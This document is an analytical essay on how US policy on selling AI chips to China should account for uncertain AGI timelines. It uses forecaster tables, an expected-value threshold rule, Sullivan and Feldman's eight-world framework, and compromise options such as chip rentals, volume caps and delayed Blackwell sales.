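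Inspectors would have to count chips at the factories of SMIC and any other Chinese manufacturer, check the numbers against supplies of memory, and follow the chips to their buyers. They would also have to look for smuggled Nvidia chips, which their owners have every reason to hide. Counting Chinese-made chips would show the United States how well China's most sensitive industry was escaping American control, and Beijing might fear that Washington would use the figures to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. Beijing would expect similar access in return, including to the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

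Denying China chips leaves fewer there to find, but it also encourages smuggling and gives China more reason to produce its own, both of which make chips harder to track. Licensed sales would leave records of the first buyers. American manufacturers could also build monitoring devices into the chips they sell, but Beijing would have to trust hardware that its rival designed to report on it.

Controls on chipmaking equipment have a clearer advantage for anyone who hopes for a treaty. China still has few factories that can make advanced AI chips, and they depend partly on foreign machines and stockpiled foreign memory. Inspectors could watch a handful of sites. If China can equip many more factories with its own machines in the 2030s, inspectors will have far more sites to watch, and Washington will have less to offer China in exchange for letting them in.

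## Choosing a chip policy when the date of AGI is uncertain

The US government has to decide which chips China can have before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, and some forecasters have shifted their dates by years within a few months. A policy that works for only one date is therefore risky, even if that date is the most likely.

### What forecasters expect

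The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts two main milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than doing most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Since August 2026 the group's forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, so a pause or a legal speed limit would make the milestones arrive later than forecast.

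Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The first must pass a fixed set of tests, and the second must also direct a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely.

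The April figures in the table come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Single dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
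| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition | 2050 |

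Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, because an AI that could replace programmers might still do badly at other jobs. Someone who values a lead because AI will speed up AI research should care most about when the Automated Coder arrives, while someone who values it for the strength of the whole economy should look at the later dates.

In August the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that the factor would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. On those estimates the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's factor, which nobody has measured well. If the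 factor is 1.2, the top of a range that METR found in a study it thought was biased downwards, the date is about May 2029. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the date is about September 2027.

Forecasts moved again in November, when METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm, but notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Kokotajlo concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median had been 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. So one well-informed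 forecaster moved his date nearly three years later and then about as much earlier within nineteen months, which is as long as a ban on chip sales can take to affect a new model.

Others find the evidence less dramatic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the fast forecasts depend on benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a computer can score. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on those benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts implied. Anthropic has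 not released comparable data, so Naam's evidence doesn't cover the company that METR studied.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule shows how likely an early AGI has to be before denying China chips is the better bet. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes soon, *D* the gain from effective denial if it does, *q* the chance that denial acts in time, and *C* the net cost of denial if AGI comes late. The expected gain is *p* × *q* × *D* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Denial is better when the gain is larger, which means when

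*p* > *C* / (*qD* + *C*)

Suppose *D* is 10 and *C* is 1. If *q* is 0.8, denial is better when *p* is above 11%. If *q* is only 0.1, because AGI will probably arrive before a ban has done much, denial is better only when *p* is above 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The next table keeps *C* at 1 and shows how the threshold changes with *D*.

| Gain from effective denial (*D*) | Threshold if *q* = 0.8 | Threshold if *q* = 0.1 |
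|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 91% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

The forecasts above say nothing about *D*, although a tenfold change in it matters as much as a tenfold change in *q*.

The rule counts the cost of denial only if AGI comes late, but denial also loses sales and invites retaliation before an early AGI. If denial cost the full *C* in either case, *p* would have to be above *C*/(*qD*). The threshold would rise only slightly at *q* = 0.8, from 11% to 12.5%, but at *q* = 0.1 it would rise from 50% to 100%, so denial would merely break even if an early AGI were certain. The right threshold is probably between the two estimates, because a few years of lost sales cost less than a few decades of them.

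Even if the median date for AGI is late, *p* may not be tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. If the chance were the same every year, a median 24 years away would imply about a 13% chance in the first five years, or 11% after allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century. The threshold at *q* = 0.8 is also 11%. Most people who expect AGI around 2050 presumably think it less likely to arrive next year than in any given year of the 2040s, so their *p* is probably lower. But to reject denial, they would still need to argue that *q* or *D* is small, as well as that AGI is probably far off.

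If *D* is zero, the threshold is 100%, and if *D* is negative, no value of *p* makes denial the better policy. *D* would be negative if, for example, denial provoked a war or wrecked a pause that would have kept an unaligned AGI from being built. Someone unsure whether *D* is positive or negative can use its expected value. With a 75% chance that *D* is 10 and a 25% chance that it is −10, the expected value is 5, which raises the threshold at *q* = 0.8 from 11% to 20%.

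*C* can also be negative. If BIS's military reasons justify the controls even without AGI, denial brings a net benefit in a late-AGI world, and any positive *D* adds to that benefit.

### Why the nearest date is not the best case for denial

AGI could come too soon for denial to work as well as too late, which a split into "soon" and "late" hides. In the next table, *q* is the chance that, when AGI arrives, denial has taken effect and China still needs foreign chips. As the arrival date gets later, *q* first rises, because turning chips into models takes time, and then falls, because China may learn to make enough of its own chips. The gain *D* stays at 10, and each year of denial reduces the net benefit by 0.2. All the numbers are again illustrative.

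| AGI arrives in | *q* | Expected gain (*q* × *D*) | Cost so far | Net value of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 7 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 7 years | 0.4 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

With these numbers, denial is worth most if AGI is about four years away. If all six dates are equally likely, its average value is 3.4, about four times its value if AGI is certain to arrive next year. So becoming more convinced that AGI is near can weaken someone's reason to support new controls, as David Manheim argued about the shortest timelines.

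The fall after four years is less certain than the rise before it. Peter Wildeford thought China was unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing before 2035. If he is right by a wide margin and *q* is still 0.8 in ten years, denial is worth 6 even then. The case for selling chips if AGI is far off therefore depends as much on forecasts of Chinese chipmaking as on forecasts of AI.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

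In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, reprinted by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman try to choose policies without settling on one forecast. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

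| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the article favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Achievable | Hard | Racing | The tightest controls that officials can enforce |
| Two | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Guarding chips and models, with selective access for allies |
| Three | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Stronger defences, with chip controls to buy time unless China has its own supply |
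| Four | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Spreading American systems abroad before China spreads its own |
| Five | Not for a long time | Hard | Racing | Controls on China together with fast exports elsewhere |
| Six | Not for a long time | Hard | Not racing | Exports to partners, with critical elements kept at home |
| Seven | Not for a long time | Easy | Racing | Wide exports, with controls of less use and sometimes harmful |
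| Eight | Not for a long time | Easy | Not racing | Wide exports |

World one most clearly favours tight controls, worlds seven and eight favour wide exports, and world five requires both. Sullivan and Feldman name export controls only for the four worlds where China is racing, so the entries for the other worlds reflect their general approach rather than a stated chip policy.

They don't recommend selling China advanced chips in any of the eight worlds. By "diffusion" they mean getting other countries to use American systems. Even in world seven, they say only that controls would achieve less and could occasionally backfire. Sullivan isn't neutral, since Brookings reports that he called the decision to sell China the H200 "nuts". But their framework shows that a plateau in AI can make other countries' markets more important without making sales to China desirable.

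If superintelligence is achievable, the evidence suggests a mixture of worlds three and four. Chinese models are only months behind, so catching up looks fairly easy. Some Chinese labs are racing, but their government behaves as if it is not racing. Sullivan and Feldman think that in world three, chip controls become essentially useless if catching up is easy because China has a good alternative supply of compute, but can still buy time if catching up is easy for other reasons. Huawei's output is far too small to provide that supply, so for now controls could still buy time.

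The two authors also recognise that policy can move the country from one world to another. For instance, tighter controls make catching up harder, and China might start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

The framework has no dates, which limits its use for chip policy. Superintelligence would count as "achievable" whether it arrived in 2028 or 2045, but new limits on chipmaking equipment would be nearly useless if it arrived in 2028 and could be decisive if it arrived in 2045. The framework's worlds are more useful for estimating *D* in the rule above. If worlds one to four are equally likely, and denial gains 40 in world one and nothing in the others, the average gain is 10. Anyone using that average should know that all of the gain comes from world one.

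### What Washington could reverse later

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely and then check how each policy would do in the others, especially the most dangerous. They ask which policies work in several worlds, which a government could reverse, and which would do damage if its best guess proved wrong. Zvi makes a similar demand of plans for AI safety. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

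Selling China the best chips fails the test in world one because it helps a racing rival at the worst possible time. Restricting exports to every country fails it in worlds seven and eight, where Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Denying China chips while selling freely to allies is rarely ideal, but it does serious damage in few of the eight worlds.

Washington can't recall chips once they are sold, but their importance fades as China's stock grows. Another million H100-equivalents would increase China's present 2.8 million by 36%. If China's stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, those chips would add only 14% to it after one year, 6% after two and 1% after four. With growth of 1.5-fold a year, they would still add 7% after four years. A single large sale is therefore a serious mistake if AGI comes within two years and probably a minor one if it comes in ten, unless Chinese labs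 have used the chips to gain a lasting advantage. The effect of sales repeated every year would not fade in this way.

Denial is formally easier to reverse, because BIS can change its licensing policy in a day, but the customers may not come back. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it. Chinese programmers who have spent years writing for Huawei's chips would also have less reason to return to Nvidia's. These losses build up slowly, so they matter most to people who expect AGI late.

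Much of that loss has already happened. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, about 2% of its total revenue. Another year of denial would therefore cost Nvidia much less than it would have in 2022, when the company had nearly the whole Chinese market.

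A government unsure about the date could deny chips for a year and then reconsider. In the earlier table, if AGI is two years away, starting a year late leaves denial only one year to work, which cuts *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 and reduces the expected gain by 4. An unnecessary year of denial loses 0.2. As before, the year is worth it if the chance of AGI in two years is above 0.2/(4 + 0.2), or about 5%. If the year of denial also permanently drove away customers worth another 0.8, the threshold would be 20%. Denial is the better policy while waiting in this example mostly because starting late loses so much.

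Who makes the rule also affects how easily a later government can change course. The International Center for Law & Economics wants controls that can adapt as the technology changes, and warns that static ones could become irrelevant or counterproductive. Congress is moving towards more rigid rules. By December 4, 2026, its leaders had approved adding three bills to the annual defence package, though the package was not yet law. As Eastland explains, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment.

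Forecasts of AGI were not the immediate cause in the account given by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It attributes the bipartisan push partly to a controversy involving Jensen Huang, and says he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 and got the job back 11 days later.

An 18-month bar would last until about the middle of 2028. That suits a government that wants to reconsider after seeing whether the predictions for 2027 come true. But if AGI then seemed likely around 2031, lifting the bar in 2028 would end denial just when it has a high value in the illustrative table. It would therefore be better to review the bar at the end of the period than to let it expire automatically.

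Equipment sales are easier to reverse than chip sales in one respect, because a lithography machine needs regular servicing while a running chip needs little from its maker. The original Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, whereas the current version requires them to get American permission. Washington could then reduce the usefulness of machines it could no longer take back, although China might learn to maintain them itself.

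### Policies between denial and open sales

The most robust compromise is to deny China advanced chips and sell them to nearly everyone else. The White House's AI Action Plan and Anthropic both recommend versions of this policy, and it fits most of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds. Its weakness is that chips can leak to China through third countries. Tracking the chips could help, because a supplier that knows where they are needs to ask honest customers fewer questions. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. On November 30, according to Eastland, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are.

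Renting chips to China is easier to reverse than selling them. If AGI suddenly seemed close, Washington could order operators to end the leases. China would immediately lose the copies of its models running on those chips, though it would keep the weights it had already trained. A rule that let Chinese companies rent chips to serve users but not to train models would preserve most of the access that Washington could reverse. However, operators would have to tell the two uses apart, and a lab could disguise a training run as serving users. BIS could try this through case-by-case licences under its November rule, unless the limits in the AI Overwatch Act prevented it.

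A volume cap limits how many chips a government could later regret selling. It also makes it harder for buyers to get around limits on each chip's quality by combining many weaker chips. But a cap set as a percentage of American sales can be very loose. The H200 programme allows China up to half of what American customers buy. Suppose a similar cap covered everything Nvidia makes, and 72% of its 2026 output went to Americans, in line with their share of the world's AI compute. Americans would get about 16.6 million H100-equivalents, and the cap would let China buy up to 8.3 million, more than nine times Huawei's production. To keep China's new supply to a fifth of America's, which would match today's ratio of total compute, Washington could allow only about 2.4 million beyond what Huawei makes, and smuggled and rented chips would count towards that total.

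Another kind of limit gives American buyers first refusal on chips. Senator Jim Banks proposed this in 2025 in the Gain AI Act, and Nvidia lobbied successfully to keep it out of that year's defence package. On December 3, 2026, Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. First refusal works much like denial while chips are scarce. Once they are plentiful, it works much like open sales, so if Huang was right that shortages last no more than two or three years, the rule would stop holding China back by about 2029, whether or not AGI was then close.

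Washington could also sell China older generations of chips while denying it the newest. President Trump has considered several versions of this. In August 2025 he suggested selling it a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed, according to PC Gamer's *Trump says Nvidia's 'super-duper advanced' Blackwell AI chips*. The B300, a Blackwell chip, is about two and a half times as fast as an H200 at 8-bit calculations, so the reduced version would still have been 1.25 to 1.75 times as fast as the H200, which he approved for sale to China four months later.

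In November 2026 Trump suggested waiting instead. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him as saying he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells "in two years or three years", once it had something better. Fox News broadcast the interview on November 18, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026). JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), an Indonesian account of Reuters' report, adds that he did not want to tell a company like Nvidia that it could make chips but not sell them. By November 30 he had ruled out giving China Blackwells, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant that China can't have the chips yet. His term ends in January 2029, so a successor would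 probably make most of the decision.

Waiting two years to sell chips reduces how much of an advantage the sale gives China. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a given number of Blackwells will be 16% as large a share of it in late 2028 as in late 2026. Chinese chips may also have improved. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 980 in 2029, and on paper it would be faster at 8-bit calculations than the B300, a Blackwell chip, although President Trump claimed that Blackwell is about ten years ahead of other chips. But if Huawei could make only a few Ascend 980s, China could still get a great deal of AI from a large supply of outdated Blackwells.

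A fixed delay favours denial for some AGI dates and sales for others, regardless of where denial does the most good. Chips sold from November 2028 would not contribute to a finished model until at least the second half of 2029. President Trump's schedule is therefore almost the same as denial for someone who expects AGI in 2028, but for someone who expects it in 2031, it would deliver the chips in plenty of time to help a Chinese lab. A better schedule would let Nvidia sell a generation of chips once Chinese factories could supply similar ones in similar quantities, or once evidence of the kind that METR and Naam are collecting had made AGI in the next few years look unlikely.
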